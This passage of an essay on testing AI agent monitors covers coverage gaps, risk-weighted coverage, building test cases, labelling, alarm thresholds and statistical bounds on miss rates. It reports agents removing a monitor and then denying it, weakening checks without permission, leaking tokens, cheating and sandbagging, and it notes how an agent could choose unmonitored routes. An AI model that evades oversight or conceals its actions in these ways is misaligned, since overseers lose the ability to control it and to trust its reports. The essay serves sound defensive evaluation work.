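The 10% could be consistent with the March figure even if the agents had been the same. If OpenAI counted all traffic from a monitored tool as covered, it would have included events that the monitor skipped.

This reconciliation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the March figure was right. The same fault may have existed before May, and a developer that measures coverage by what it intends to monitor would not have noticed it. The "less than 0.1%" figure was a fairly narrow measure that readers could easily have mistaken for a broad one.

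### Weighting coverage by risk

Since a small unmonitored share can hold much of the risk, coverage should be weighted by the harm that each session could do.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company monitors 99.2% of its million sessions a month, leaving 8,000 unmonitored. If 10,000 of the million sessions have sensitive access and 2,000 of those are unmonitored, coverage is only 80% where it matters most. Overall coverage would be 99.2% even if all 8,000 unmonitored sessions had sensitive access.

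Gaps in monitoring may well coincide with sensitive access, because researchers who work on unreleased models often need unusual permissions and build their own tools. A tool that one team built last week is less likely to be connected to the monitor than one that the whole company uses. OpenAI's March gap was mainly in bespoke and local setups. A company in that position should find out whether those setups had sensitive access before it takes reassurance from the 0.1% figure.

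To put risk into the figure, the company can sort its sessions into classes, give each class *i* a weight *wᵢ* for the harm that a session in it could do, and calculate

weighted coverage = Σ *wᵢmᵢ* / Σ *wᵢnᵢ*,

where *nᵢ* is the number of sessions in the class and *mᵢ* is the number that the monitor judged. If a sensitive session has 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, coverage in the example falls from 99.2% to about 90%. With a weight of 1,000 it falls to about 82%.

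Choosing the weights requires judgement, and a developer that dislikes its score can change them. It should therefore also publish the coverage of each class, which requires no weights and is harder to manipulate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside evaluators check whether monitors adequately cover "consequential" agent activity, which could address the same concern.

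Weighting also helps avoid an easy mistake in calculating the chain of success rates, which is to use the share of all activity that is monitored. The calculation should use the share of harmful *attempts* that reach a monitor, and the two shares are equal only if attempts are spread evenly across activity. Only an agent with some way of reaching a model can try to steal it, for example. If the relevant coverage is 80% and the other three rates stay at 95%, 90% and 95%, the safeguards stop about 65% of attempts, compared with the 80% that the company would calculate from a coverage of 99%. An agent that knew which routes were unmonitored, and could choose among them, might reduce the figure much further. Even the weighted average overstates coverage for that kind of agent, so the company should look at its worst-covered sensitive route.

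### Keeping the figure current

Coverage changes whenever someone adds a tool, and METR's estimates describe OpenAI's system as it stood on or before 21 July. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a layered system that starts with probes that read a model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model and automated investigations. A developer with a layered system has to report coverage for each layer, because a session that only the first layer has examined has had a much lighter check than one that went through all of them. By December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also described monitoring during training. METR's exercise did not establish the coverage of this expanded system, so the July estimates cannot be treated as current.

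Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside assessments run continuously so that evaluators can follow such changes. Between assessments, a developer can keep its own figure up to date in fairly simple ways.

The most basic check is to repeat the count automatically every day. A program matches the session identifiers in the server records against the monitor's verdicts and lists the sessions without a verdict. It should also compare the company's total chip use with the amount used by known routes, because any remaining use suggests that the list of routes is incomplete. The developer has to save the necessary records from the start. METR could give only a rough estimate for the Codex gap because the data did not exist.

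Comparing logs will not reveal activity that is missing from all of them. To find these gaps, testers can send harmless, marked activity through each route. They might have an agent open an empty file with a distinctive name, then check that the session appears in the server records and that the monitor returned a verdict on it. This shows whether activity reaches the monitor, but testing whether the monitor would recognise a real attack takes far more varied cases.

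A few marked sessions can reveal a large gap but will probably miss a small one. If a route loses 10% of its sessions at random, there is a 12% chance that 20 marked sessions all arrive, and only a 0.5% chance that 50 do. If the route loses 0.8%, there is about a 67% chance that all 50 arrive. The marked sessions need to resemble real work in length and tool use, because many faults are not random. Fifty one-minute sessions would miss a fault that affects only sessions lasting several hours.

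The developer also needs an alarm that goes off when the monitor stops working. It should alert someone when the ratio of verdicts to sessions in the server records drops. The developer should track this ratio separately for each route, because a single ratio for the whole company could hide the complete loss of a small route. The monitor's error rate is a poor basis for the alarm, because events that never reach the monitor cannot cause it to return an error. At OpenAI, errors were below 0.2% of requests during a period when about 10% of eligible Codex traffic was probably going unmonitored.

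This alarm should run on a system that the agents cannot alter. Constantin mentions a report that a GPT-6 Astra agent at OpenAI removed a safety monitor and then denied it. For routes with sensitive access, the developer can also have agents pause automatically when verdicts stop arriving. Some legitimate work will then stop whenever the monitor breaks, but that gives the people who want the work done a reason to get the monitor repaired.

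## Choosing and building the test cases

A monitor that receives every session can still miss harmful ones, and a measured miss rate applies only to harms like those in the test cases. Case coverage is the extent to which the test cases represent the range of harms that matter. It is independent of monitoring coverage, since a company could monitor all of its agents with a monitor tested only on cases involving stolen passwords.

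### Starting from harms

It is better to start from what the company could lose and work back to the agent than to start by listing attacks, because testers tend to list the attacks they know how to stage. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) sets out the steps of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method safety engineers use for this. Analysts first identify the losses and the hazards that lead to them. They then model which people and systems control which others, and check each control action for four ways it could be unsafe: it might be missing when needed, present when not needed, badly timed, or too long or short.

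People listing possible attacks can easily overlook omissions, such as an agent quietly skipping a security check. Skipping the check doesn't look like an attack, but the flaw the check would have found still reaches customers.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applied the method to an agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and works with sensitive code, partly so that a developer could check the coverage of a safety case. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the final step, in which analysts write "loss scenarios" that trace how an unsafe action could produce a hazardous state. Testers can turn each group of similar scenarios into a category of test case. A very short version for a coding agent might look like this.

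| What the agent can reach | What it could damage | Category of test case |
|---|---|---|
| Files and databases | Work that has no backup | Destroying data |
| Passwords and access keys | Accounts and systems outside its task | Leaking secrets |
| Code that the company releases | Customers who run the software | Inserting a security flaw |
| Tests, reviews and logs | The company's ability to notice the other three | Weakening checks |

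Testers need a longer list of possible harmful actions for an agent with more access. *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, includes sabotaging safety research and secretly corrupting other models' training. It describes the work as substantial because testers must try to identify every way an intelligent system could sabotage a complex safety system. No such list will be complete, so testers also need some idea of how much theirs omits.

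### Filling a grid

A monitor may catch an act in a run of ten steps and miss the same act in a run of a thousand. Testers should therefore vary the setting, run length and subtlety of the harm as well as its type. Four types of harm, three settings, three lengths and three levels of subtlety make 108 combinations, and testing each one ten times with different cases would require 1,080 cases. Grey and Segerie (2025) call this growth a "combinatorial explosion" in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of AI safety evaluations.

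Software testers partly solve this by making sure that every *pair* of values occurs together at least once, such as leaked secrets with long runs. Twelve well-chosen cells are enough here. But this can miss a weakness that appears only when three features occur together, so it makes sense to fill every cell for the worst harms and use pairs for the rest.

The grid below leaves out the setting to keep it small. Each cell gives the number of cases the monitor caught, and the figures are invented.

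| Harm | Short, obvious | Short, subtle | Long, obvious | Long, subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying data | 40 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 75 of 75 |
| Leaking secrets | 40 of 40 | 19 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 | 73 of 75 |
| Inserting a security flaw | 15 of 15 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 5 | **1 of 5** | 27 of 35 |
| Weakening checks | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | **untested** | **untested** | 15 of 15 |
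| **Total** | 105 of 105 | 51 of 55 | 24 of 25 | 10 of 15 | **190 of 200** |

The monitor caught 95% of the cases overall, but only 77% of the security flaws and one in five of the long, subtle ones. The average is high because more than half the cases were short and obvious, which are the easiest to make. The total for weakened checks looks perfect, although nobody tried a long run. (Five cases are far too few to settle a miss rate, but one catch in five is enough to justify making more.)

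*Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a monitor that OpenAI previously ran in production. In one set of 100 harmful transcripts, the average miss rate was about 23%, but it was 74% for one type of harm, 45% for another, and below 2% for three others. The set had no cases of a sixth type.

They also tried to stage the theft of a model's weights. None of the 222 attempts in their results succeeded, so this cell, probably the most serious in the study, was empty. That is mildly reassuring about the agent, but it was a fairly small model, and a more capable one might succeed. The result also gives no evidence about whether the monitor would catch a theft. Testers should mark such a cell "untested" and make no claim about it in the safety case.

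### Where harmful examples come from

Testers can get harmful cases from four main sources, and each has different strengths.

| Source | What it shows | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged runs in a safe environment | Whether the monitor catches an agent that actually carries out the harm | Building realistic environments | The agent is following a tester's instructions, which can affect how it writes and acts |
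| Written or edited transcripts | How the monitor handles cases that are hard to stage | Checking that the events make sense | The transcript may describe something that would not have worked |
| Past incidents | Whether the monitor catches something that really happened | Finding and keeping the records | Only incidents that somebody noticed are available |
| Minor real misbehaviour | How the monitor handles agents acting without a tester's prompting | Reading many ordinary sessions | The agent may not have been trying hard to hide |

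METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes a typical staged run. The agent gets an ordinary main task and a secret side task. The monitor sees the main task and the transcript, but not the instructions for the side task. AISI advises that a side task shouldn't require any access that the main task doesn't, because otherwise a monitor could succeed just by flagging unnecessary access. METR listed the small size and low diversity of its task set as an important limitation.

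Even with good tasks, the result depends heavily on how testers produce the attempts. Griffin and colleagues kept the monitor and tasks fixed, but the measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%. Whether any of these rates describes real use is a separate question.

Written transcripts can fill almost any cell with little effort, and most of the work is in checking them. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) took starting points from existing benchmarks and had Gemma 4 write everything else. The researchers corrected known defects, such as tools that returned nothing, and tried other models to see whether the results depended on Gemma being both writer and monitor. When Griffin and colleagues edited transcripts, they could not rerun the changed actions, so a model had to judge whether the harm would still have happened.

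Past incidents need no such judgement, though there are few of them. Anthropic's internal log of agents' misbehaviour includes an agent that deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. When Anthropic tested the classifiers that approve or block actions in its coding tool, Claude Code, they missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, according to gu-log (2026). Pooling the two sets would have given a miss rate of about 6% and hidden the higher rate on real actions. The sets contain different harms, though, so the results don't show that synthetic cases are easier to catch.

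Incidents can also reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to test for. Griffin and colleagues describe one in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during a cybersecurity evaluation. When Anthropic later ran its offline monitoring on the full record, the monitoring flagged only around 1% of the actions. This was not necessarily a complete miss, because a single flag can be enough if someone acts on it. But according to Griffin and colleagues, no monitor evaluation had caught the weakness.

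Minor misbehaviour is much more common. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real coding sessions. In the public part of the data, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening review or monitoring without permission. At that rate, collecting 200 severe cases would take about 10,500 sessions. An advantage of these cases is that no tester scripted them. However, Transluce found that the severe cases often came from overeagerness, with agents reasoning that a shortcut was "pragmatic", so a monitor that catches them might still miss an agent that plans carefully.

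METR had the same difficulty when it built the labelled collection of 10,919 transcripts described in *MALT* (2025). It found 103 unprompted examples of agents cheating on tasks, but no severe unprompted examples of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). It filled the gap with 1,505 prompted runs, many of which it considered too obvious. It probably makes sense for most developers to use all four sources and report the results for each separately, so that a large set of easy cases can't hide a poor result on a small set of real ones.

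### Harmless cases that look alarming

A monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero, so the test needs harmless cases too. Routine work, such as changing the colour of a button, is a weak test because almost any monitor will allow it. The useful cases are those where a user asked the agent to delete an old database, replace a password or switch off a broken test. A monitor that simply reacts to deletions will do well on cases of destroyed data, and only the deletions that users requested will show that it flags legitimate work too.

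One solution is to pair each harmful case with a harmless counterpart, as *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) does in its 3,010 test samples. Across 22 models, it found a consistent trade-off between misses and false alarms.

Paired harmless and attack runs can differ in ways unrelated to harm. In *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench*, Kucukkurt and Elasky matched 550 harmless runs to 550 attacks, using the same model and the same 116 tasks. They found that the harmless runs always used one name for a part of a routine command, while the attacks always used another. A monitor trained on these runs could have separated them perfectly without recognising any harm. They made the names the same and removed the final "submit" step, which appeared in every harmless run but only 78% of the attacks.

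On the finished set, GPT 5.6 Luna caught 92.5% of the attacks and Kimi K3 caught 85.8%. But Luna also flagged 31.5% of the harmless runs, compared with 2.4% for Kimi K3, which would make Luna unusable for most purposes at that setting. Anyone testing on attacks alone would have missed these false alarms and chosen Luna.

### Long transcripts

Length deserves its own column in the grid because monitors that do well on short runs can fail badly on long ones. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, took transcripts from a simulated bank-transfer task and lengthened them artificially. They measured the "suspicion gap", which is

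average suspicion score of harmful transcripts − average suspicion score of harmless transcripts.

A useful monitor should, on average, give harmful transcripts clearly higher suspicion scores than harmless ones. In transcripts of more than 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), standard monitors gave the harmless ones higher scores on average. A test with only harmful cases could easily miss this failure, because a monitor that rates every long transcript as suspicious will catch nearly all the long attacks and get an excellent score.

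*The Oversight Gap* (2026) varied transcript length from 2 to 64 turns. When nothing in a transcript could separate harmful cases from harmless ones, monitors stayed at chance, between 49.6% and 50.3%, at every length. When monitors had more information, their average performance declined smoothly as transcripts grew, but no individual monitor followed that curve. Two of the seven were near-perfect on short transcripts and barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-transcript results predicted this. A developer therefore can't assume that a published average applies to its own monitor.

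Both studies used artificial transcripts, and 64 turns is short compared with a session that lasts several hours. Long real runs also contain abandoned plans, errors and changes of instruction, which might make monitoring harder or easier. Developers should take long harmless runs from their own traffic and stage harmful runs of similar length. They should also vary where the harm occurs, since a monitor might detect harm well at the start of a transcript but poorly in the middle.

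Evaluators should also test the monitor with the same setup it will have in deployment. METR's monitor for MALT split each transcript into chunks and repeated the first five messages in every chunk as context. This keeps each input short, but the monitor may miss harm that is visible only across several chunks.

### Deciding which cases are harmful

An agent in a staged run can do harm even if testers didn't tell it to. Kucukkurt and Elasky treated a run as harmless if the agent had no harmful side task. They then had another model screen the 550 runs and replaced 12 that it found highly suspicious. In nine of those, the agent had read a sensitive database key and put it into its solution, sent it elsewhere or used it when the task didn't require it. Most security teams would call that harmful. Replacing the runs was reasonable, but it may have made the harmless set slightly easier to recognize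 as harmless, because it removed the most alarming-looking runs.

To settle such cases consistently, testers need written rules before they label anything. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* has unusually detailed rules. A user's approval excuses an agent that bypasses a check only if the user knew about the bypass. Restoring the check afterwards doesn't excuse the bypass. A case is severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. Labellers mark a case as a "tough call" if the arguments on each side are about equally strong. Testers also need a rule for whether failed attempts count. METR counted them in MALT, partly because it was often unclear what success would mean.

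At least two people should label each case without seeing each other's answers, and preferably neither should have built the monitor. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), Im and a second person independently labelled 120 agent runs, then met to resolve their differences. Im also published the labels from before the meeting, so others can check how far the two had agreed. But Im had built the evaluators under study, and the second person was a colleague at the same company, so they may have shared assumptions that led them to agree on wrong labels.

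Even careful labellers often disagree. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, reports that two researchers gave exactly the same label 78% of the time. They agreed on the severity of the damage in 71% of cases and on the cause in 65%. A safety case that sets a stricter requirement for severe harm relies on the severity label, which is one of the least reliable.

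The study reports percentage agreement and avoids a common alternative, Cohen's kappa, because kappa can be low when one label is rare, even if people agree at high rates. Kappa removes the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people label 1,000 transcripts. They both call the same ten harmful, and each calls another ten harmful that the other does not. They agree on 98% of transcripts, but chance alone would give about 96%, so kappa is only 0.49.

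The low kappa in this example seems to deserve attention. At least one person called 30 of the transcripts harmful, but both did so for only ten. This overlap is the most useful of the three figures for a monitor's test set, and testers should always report it.

Wrong labels also limit how low a miss rate a test can show. If 2% of the cases labelled harmful are really harmless, a perfect monitor will let them through and appear to miss 2%. A developer that needs to show a miss rate of 0.5% can't do so with these labels, even by adding more cases of the same quality.

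Testers can re-examine every miss and correct any wrong labels. But if they check only the misses, every correction favours the monitor, and harmless cases mislabelled as harmful still count as catches when the monitor flags them. Testers should also check a sample of the catches.

The opposite mistake, overlooking a harmful case, is more dangerous. Suppose that real sessions contain 220 harmful cases and people recognise only 200 of them. The monitor misses ten of the 200, so its miss rate appears to be 5%. If it also misses the 20 that people overlooked, its true miss rate is 30 out of 220, or nearly 14%. Monitors and people may well overlook the same subtle cases, so this could be a common error in test sets drawn from real sessions.

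Transcripts labelled harmless need checking too. MALT includes 8,229 transcripts that METR presumed harmless without a manual review, and METR expected about 6% of those labels, or nearly 500, to be wrong. That is far more than all the transcripts with unprompted misbehaviour in the collection. METR reported its monitors' results only on transcripts that people had reviewed.

### Keeping some cases from the monitor's builders

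Suppose a monitor misses 30 of 200 test cases (15%), and its builders rewrite its instructions until it catches all 200. Its miss rate on new cases might now be 3%, or it might still be 15%, and testers can no longer use the 200 cases to tell which. They therefore need a held-out set of cases that the builders never see.

Testers should keep similar cases together when they divide them between the builders and a held-out set. If they stage ten versions of one theft and give the builders five, the other five are hardly new. METR divided MALT by task. It published 7,179 transcripts from tasks that were already public and kept the other 3,740 private, partly to have a held-out set. Keeping cases private also makes it less likely that a future model will learn them in training.

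Testers can go further and hold out an entire type of harm. For example, if the builders have never seen an agent weakening checks, the monitor's result on cases of that type is some evidence of how it handles harms nobody anticipated.

Held-out cases become less useful over time, because builders learn something about the set each time testers explain a miss. Testers should therefore normally report only totals for each cell and add new cases regularly. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is no longer a held-out case for OpenAI's monitor, because the company used lessons from it to improve the monitor. The case is still worth running after every change to check that an old weakness hasn't returned.

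### Estimating what the list leaves out

An incident log can give a rough idea of how much a list of harms omits. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the types of incident that have occurred exactly once:

share of future incidents that will be of unseen types ≈ types seen once / incidents sampled.

If 12 of 200 sampled incidents are each the only one of their type, the estimate is 12/200, or 6%.

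This works because, if we pick one of the 200 incidents at random, the chance that its type is absent from the other 199 is exactly 12 in 200. If the next incident comes from the same source, the chance that its type is new should be about the same.

The estimate is imprecise because there are so few incidents. If eight other types each occurred twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 1% to 11%. The estimate also depends on how finely people divide incidents into types. Putting a deleted code branch and a deleted database into one category would reduce the number of types seen once and lower the estimate, even though the company had learned nothing new. The estimate also ignores severity, so the 6% of incidents that are of unseen types could include most of the serious damage.

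The estimate assumes that future incidents will come from the same mixture as past ones. A new model breaks this assumption because it may have abilities and behaviors that the old one lacked, and a change in the agents' tools or permissions breaks it too. The sample also has to include incidents that nobody noticed at the time, since a log of detected incidents can be used to estimate only how many types of *detectable* incident are missing.

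The assumption fails completely if an adversary chooses the type of harm. An agent that wants to avoid the monitor won't pick types at their past frequencies. If it knows or guesses which types the monitor handles badly, it may choose one of those every time, and all of its attempts could be of unseen types. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore best suited to accidents and overeagerness, which make up the examples Anthropic has given from its log.

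For deliberate harm, a developer can ask a red team that hasn't seen the list to write its own. If the team lists ten serious harms and four are missing from the grid, the grid needs more work. Even if none are missing, a more capable agent might think of harms that neither group of people did.

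## Scoring the tests: miss rates, false alarms and sample sizes

Once testers have a set of labelled cases, they can run the monitor on it and count the misses and false alarms. Both counts depend on how suspicious a transcript has to look before the monitor flags it, and chance may also affect both considerably.

### The alarm threshold

Many monitors give each transcript a suspicion score, say from 0 to 100, and flag it if the score reaches a threshold the developer sets. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful transcripts but also flags more harmless ones. The catch rate (100% minus the miss rate) depends on the threshold, and it reaches 100% at a threshold of 0, where the monitor flags every transcript. A catch rate is therefore informative only alongside the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

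Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts a day, five of them are harmful, and a person needs ten minutes to review each flag. The table shows one imaginary monitor at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Catch rate | False alarm rate | False flags a day | Hours spent on false flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 98% | 3% | 30,000 | 5,000 | 0.02% |
| 70 | 95% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 167 | 0.47% |
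| 90 | 70% | 0.005% | 50 | 8 | 6.5% |

Even at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the 167 hours of daily review would require 28 people, each reviewing flags for six hours a day, including weekends. They would see about 210 false flags for every real one. After dismissing 200 flags in a row, a reviewer may well dismiss the next one out of habit, so false alarms can cause missed attacks as well as waste time. In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, a set of slides mainly about aircraft, Rushby also calls false alarms a "danger as well as nuisance".

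When harm is this rare, catching more of it barely raises the share of flagged transcripts that are harmful. Catching all five harmful transcripts at the middle threshold would raise that share from 0.47% to 0.50%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 4.5%. *The First Positive*, an article on medical testing, gives a more extreme example. If one person in 250,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but gives a false positive for one healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9% of people who test positive have the disease. If the test detected only 90% of cases, that figure would fall only to 4.5%.

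It therefore makes sense to base the threshold on how many flags the reviewers can handle. If they have 20 hours a day, they can handle 120 flags, which is 0.012% of a million transcripts. The developer runs the monitor on harmless transcripts and sets the threshold at the score that only 0.012% of them reach. Testers then run the held-out harmful cases and count the misses, but only after the threshold is set.

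Setting a threshold this high takes a lot of harmless transcripts. In a sample of 100,000, only about 12 would reach it, and with a count that small the true average could be anywhere from 6 to 21. Reviewers who planned for 120 flags a day might therefore get as few as 60 or as many as 210. Harmless transcripts are easy to collect from ordinary traffic, but someone should still read the highest-scoring ones, since any real misbehaviour in the sample is likely to be among them.

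OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents produced much less review work than the middle row of the table. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company's safety oversight and security response teams reviewed the roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from five months of monitoring. That is about seven alerts a day, which would take a little over an hour to review at ten minutes each. The workload could be this light because the threshold for raising an alert was high.

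Monitors should also be compared at the same false alarm rate. In the test described earlier, GPT 5.6 Luna caught more attacks than Kimi K3 but flagged far more harmless runs. To compare them fairly, a tester would raise Luna's threshold until it flagged only 2.4% of harmless runs, as Kimi K3 did, then recount the attacks it caught. Even 2.4% would mean 24,000 false flags a day at the imaginary company, so the most useful comparison would be at a rate far lower than either monitor achieved.

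### No misses in *n* cases

Suppose a monitor catches all 200 harmful cases in a test. Its miss rate on the test is zero, but a monitor that misses one attack in 200 on average would also have a good chance of catching them all. The confidence bound is the highest miss rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence level, and it is easy to calculate when there are no misses.

If the true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the monitor catches any one case with probability 1 − *p* and catches all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As *p* rises, a perfect score becomes less likely. The 95% bound is the value of *p* at which its probability has fallen to 5%:

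(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 200 cases this gives 1.5%. There is also a shortcut. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised it in their 1983 paper, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for more than 30 cases. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications from the new keyhole operations.

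The table gives the number of independent cases a developer needs for several bounds, with the exact formula.

| Bound on the miss rate | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.005% | about 59,900 | about 94,900 |

The 0.5% row corresponds to the requirement worked out earlier for a security flaw in released software, and the 0.005% row to the one for the theft of a company's most valuable model. Only the number of cases in the 0.5% row is realistic to stage.

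The bound also shows that a few cases in one cell of a test grid establish little. Catching five out of five long, subtle cases is compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%. A developer that reports a bound for the whole test should also report one for each cell, since an agent's real attempts may all fall in one cell.

A 95% upper bound of 1% on the miss rate means that a monitor with a miss rate of 1% or more would get a result this good at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 1%. The 5% limit no longer holds if the developer tests several monitors and reports only the best result. Suppose it tests 20 unrelated monitors, each with a true miss rate of exactly 1%, on 299 new cases each. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them catches every case. If the developer reports only that monitor, readers will see what looks like strong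 evidence that its miss rate is below 1%, even though a perfect score was likely without any monitor being that good. The developer should therefore report every monitor it tested, or test the best one again on new cases.

People sometimes want a best guess as well as a bound. Razzaghi describes an estimate that uses the miss rate at which a perfect score has a 50% probability, instead of 5%. That rate is 1 − 0.5^(1/*n*), or about 0.7/*n*. After 200 catches out of 200, the best guess would be about 0.35%, compared with a bound of 1.5%.

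### When the monitor misses some cases

If the monitor misses *k* of the *n* cases, the bound is the miss rate at which *k* or fewer misses would have a probability of 5%. Testers find the value of *p* that satisfies

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, adding up the terms from *i* = 0 to *i* = *k*.

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* missed cases from *n*. This is the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, method, and any statistics package can solve the equation. When *k* = 0, only one term remains and the equation is the same as before.

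In the very short safety case described earlier, the claim was that safeguards would stop at least 95% of attempts, and the evidence was that the monitor had flagged 190 of 200 test cases. The observed miss rate is 5%, but the upper bound is 8.3%. So even if the people and procedures behind the monitor were perfect, this test would only support a claim that safeguards stop about 91.7% of attempts. A test with 200 cases would support the 95% claim only if the monitor missed no more than four.

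A good monitor can easily fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 2.5%, half the rate the developer allows, it has only a 44% chance of missing four or fewer cases. If its true miss rate is 1%, the chance is about 95%. The developer should do this calculation, called a power analysis, before building the cases. Otherwise it may spend months on a test that its monitor will probably fail despite being good enough.

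Bounds can also mislead a developer choosing between monitors. Suppose an old monitor missed 40 of 1,000 cases and a new one missed none of 50. The old monitor's bound is 5.2%, and the new one's is higher, at 5.8%, only because testers gave it fewer cases. A developer that chose the lower bound would keep the old monitor. But if the developer had no prior view about either miss rate, the results give roughly an 87% chance that the new monitor is better.

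*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen for caution may backfire when people use them in later decisions. It recommends being "candid" instead, by openly stating what is already known and combining it with the test results. That is good advice for choosing between two monitors, but it seems riskier for a claim in a safety case, because the developer that supplies the prior knowledge also wants the claim to succeed. An assessor can ask for any figure that uses prior knowledge to appear next to the bound calculated without it, so that readers can see how much of the confidence came from the test.

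### Repeated runs and related cases

All of these bounds assume independent cases, but repeated runs of the same task are not independent. Testers often repeat tasks because building a realistic one takes much more work than running an agent on it again. They may run each of 30 tasks six times and report 180 results, which makes the test look larger. If the monitor catches every attack, the formula for independent cases gives a bound of 1.7% on the miss rate.

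But the six runs of a task share the same files, the same harmful goal and probably much the same plan. If the monitor recognises the attack in one run, it will probably recognise it in the other five. The strength of this resemblance is the correlation within a task. A correlation of 0 means that one run's result gives no information about the others, and a correlation of 1 means that all six runs always have the same result. With *m* runs of each task and a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent cases is approximately

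total runs / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

For a correlation of 0.5 this is 180/3.5, or about 51. The bound is then about 5.7%, more than three times what the testers would have reported.

| Correlation within a task | Effective number of cases | Bound with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 1.7% |
| 0.2 | 90 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 51 | 5.7% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

More runs of the same 30 tasks would not help much. At a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of cases cannot exceed 60 however many runs are added, so the bound cannot fall below 4.9%. Running 180 different tasks once each would lower it to 1.7%, provided the tasks really differed. Different tasks that rely on the same trick are also related, so testers should group cases by the idea behind the attack as well as by task.

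Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to measure the effect when a test produces a mixture of results. The usual measure of uncertainty in an average is its standard error, and a 95% range extends about two standard errors either side. Miller adds a term for related cases:

SE = √( SE₀² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*) ).

SE₀ is the standard error for independent cases, *s*ᵢ is the score of run *i*, and *s̄* is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different runs in the same group. If runs in a group tend to score above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

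Suppose the monitor misses nine of the 180 runs, or 5%. The formula for independent cases gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points however the misses are spread across tasks. Miller's formula gives 1.4 points if nine tasks account for one miss each, but 3.6 points if one task accounts for six misses and another for three. In the second case, the monitor handles two tasks badly, and 30 tasks are too few to show how common such tasks are.

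The correction is often large, but it varies so much between tests that it should be calculated for each one. Miller calculated it for three widely used tests of language models. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its corrected standard error was just over three times the uncorrected one. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, DROP was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. The correction nearly doubled the standard error for a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, but raised it by only 10% for another reading test.

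Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero when the monitor catches every case, because all the scores are equal. A perfect result therefore gives no information about the correlation, even though this is when a developer needs it most. The developer can instead estimate the correlation from an earlier version of the monitor that missed some cases. Without such data, the cautious choice is to count each task as one case, which gives the 9.5% bound in the example.

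Related results can also help testers. Suppose that two monitors score the same 200 cases. The first misses 20, and the second misses only ten, all of them among those 20. Treating the totals as separate experiments gives a difference of five percentage points with a standard error of 2.6, which could be chance. But the second monitor caught ten cases that the first missed, and missed none that the first caught. Miller recommends calculating the difference case by case, which reduces the standard error to 1.5 points and makes the improvement clear.

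### Why testing cannot establish very small failure rates

Under the rule of three, reducing the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many cases. Engineers who certify aircraft face the same problem. Rushby describes a rule that no catastrophic failure should occur in the operational life of all aeroplanes of one type, which is around a billion (10⁹) flight hours. A manufacturer can test for perhaps 100,000 (10⁵) hours.

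Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much such a test is worth. If software has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the observer has no other information about it, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

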